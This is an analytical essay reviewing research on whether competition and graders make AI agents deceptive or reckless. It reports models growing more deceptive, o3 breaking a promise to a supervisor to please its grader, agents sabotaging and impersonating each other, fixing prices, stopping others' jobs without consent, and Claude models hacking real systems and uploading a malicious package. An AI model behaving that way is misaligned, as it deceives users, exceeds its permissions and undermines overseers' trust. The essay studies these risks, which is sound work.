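In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a reward that did depend on beating an alternative. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and an audience of 20 people, simulated by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. The table shows a variant in which they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

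The study compared the trained model with the original on new products, candidates and stories. It used a separate model, GPT-4o, to check for claims the source material did not support.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
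| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56 per cent of the time.

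Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Across 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49. The paper's abstract makes the pattern look tidier than it is by pairing a 6.3 per cent gain in sales from one training method with a 14 per cent rise in deception from the other.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and education instead of giving them life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign messages still increased. False claims in the campaign messages did not increase on average, and the social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour slightly less.

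It is unclear how much of the deception came from competition, because the "rival" was another draft by the same model and neither draft could respond to the other. A salesperson paid for each sale might learn to exaggerate even without a competitor. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would have to train a second copy of the model on how likely each customer was to buy from a single pitch, and compare how often the two copies misled people.

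The audience also had no way to check the facts. El and Zou note that real users might know better and punish false claims. A customer who discovers that the case is not silicone can return it, which makes the lie less profitable. Damages similarly make a reckless gamble less attractive in a contest.

### Learning what the grader wants

Training might also teach a model the more general strategy of working out how it will be graded and doing whatever earns a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model seeking a high score behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

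The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same task, and the difference in their behaviour showed whether they followed the grader or the leadership.

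In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but the task later turned out to be impossible to finish without it. The table shows how often two versions of the model broke the promise. They come from early and late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
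|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early version's rate changed by 16 percentage points depending on what the model believed about its grader, while the late version's changed by 78. The late version had also broken the promise nearly nine times in ten before it read any of the documents.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, leadership or European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the model's behaviour changed much less over training. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. But the trend was weaker in some kinds of coding task, and the researchers do not know why.

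Reinforcement learning may also not always produce reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after a similar kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways.

One hypothesis, which *Physics of RL* reaches with a simple mathematical model, is that more varied training makes models more reward-seeking. Suppose a model practises 10,000 times. If it always practises the same game, a trick that works only in that game has 10,000 chances to earn a reward. If it practises 100 games equally, each such trick has only 100 chances, while working out what the grader rewards can help all 10,000 times. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework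 for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

A reward-seeking model, though, would be trying to satisfy a grader rather than beat a rival, so it would try to win only where it thought the grader rewarded winning. If the explanation is right, trying to beat others would become a general habit only if it was rewarded across many of the training tasks. None of these studies tested that.

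### Agents whose users compete

Even an agent with no interest in winning may have to deal with rivals if several users want the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget, a doctor's calendar or the last places in a software release.

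The teams usually did worse than a single agent working for everybody. In the budget test, Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another completed work worth 30 per cent of the best possible total, while a single Opus 5 agent reached 64 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

Many agents did nothing, whereas one would expect agents in a race to grab the budget before anyone else could. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as the teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models were more aggressive and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 4 and 7 times per run. But when this happened, the group usually ended up with a better result than in other runs of the same scenario, so the agents may have been clearing away less important work.

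The test closest to a race involved four software changes and too little time to check and merge them all before a release. Teams of Opus 5 agents delivered 81 per cent of the possible value, compared with 92 per cent for a single agent. When the researchers told the agents which changes the release manager considered most important, the teams did about as well as the single agent or better. An agent determined to get its own user's change into the release would have had reason to ignore the manager's priorities.

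Haste caused some failures. Agents arranging a group meal or trip often placed the order before reading a message from another user's agent. Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs in which Opus 5 teams had ignored a user's request, this time barring agents from checking out until they had read their messages. The teams then honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when the runs were repeated without the rule. Like the checks that stock exchanges impose on every order, the rule slowed all the agents equally.

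Conflict was much fiercer when only one agent could succeed. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a competitor's.

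Each of these agents had an absolute objective and no instruction to beat anyone, but the objectives were incompatible, so the agents behaved like rivals. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their users' tasks. An agent that had fully adopted its user's goal would probably not have conceded so easily.

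Anthropic also put agents in charge of competing shops and told each to maximise its profit. The agents began to agree on minimum prices almost at once, and when they could not send messages, they matched each other's public prices. They avoided a price war because it would have hurt them all. But agents that could not coordinate their use of a shared job queue flooded it with requests, making 2.4 million in one run to get 117 jobs accepted. Whether the agents competed seems to have depended heavily on what they could gain and whether they could coordinate.

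### Recklessness without a rival

An agent can also take serious risks when it has no competitor. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

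Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. It did not identify any rival the models were trying to beat, so the assigned task seems to have been enough to motivate them. In earlier tests of what it calls agentic misalignment, Anthropic had found that models preferred ethical ways to reach their goals, but consistently chose to cause harm rather than fail when the test left them no other way.

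These cases resemble NASA before the loss of Columbia more than the crews at Jutland. When an AI company is in a race and its agent ignores a warning, the agent may simply be trying to finish its task. Someone who knew only about the race and the ignored warning might instead conclude that the agent had taken on the company's goal of winning.

### How much an agent inherits

The strong version of the inheritance idea is that an agent built or used by a competitive organisation will adopt that organisation's relative objective and accept more risk to beat its rivals, even if nobody tells it to. No experiment described here shows this. The models in the race game were told about a rival in their instructions, El and Zou's models were rewarded for being chosen, and the agents that fought over a program had tasks that could not all succeed.

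A weaker version is better supported. A company in a hurry may choose a grader that rewards finished work and misses skipped checks. The experiments with o3 suggest that a model can learn to follow such a grader even when it knows that the developers want something else. The agent would then have a thin safety margin without knowing that its developer was in a race. But it is still a conjecture that competition leads companies to choose worse graders, and the result from Olmo 3 shows that a model trained with such a grader does not always learn to follow it.

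If agents wanted to beat rivals, developers might reduce the danger by removing rivals from the instructions and rewards. But if agents have learned to finish tasks by any means, that would change little, and developers would have to make the grader catch and penalise skipped checks.

An experiment could test whether AI agents skip safety checks because they were trained to compete or because they are under pressure to finish. Researchers could train one copy of a model to reach a fixed score on a set of tasks and another to beat an opponent's score, choosing the opponent so that both copies succeed equally often. They could then give both copies an unfamiliar task with optional safety checks, mentioning a rival in half of each copy's runs. If the copy trained to beat an opponent skipped more checks even in runs that didn't mention a rival, competition in training would have had a lasting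 effect. If both copies skipped the same number, with or without a rival, the pressure to finish would be the better explanation.
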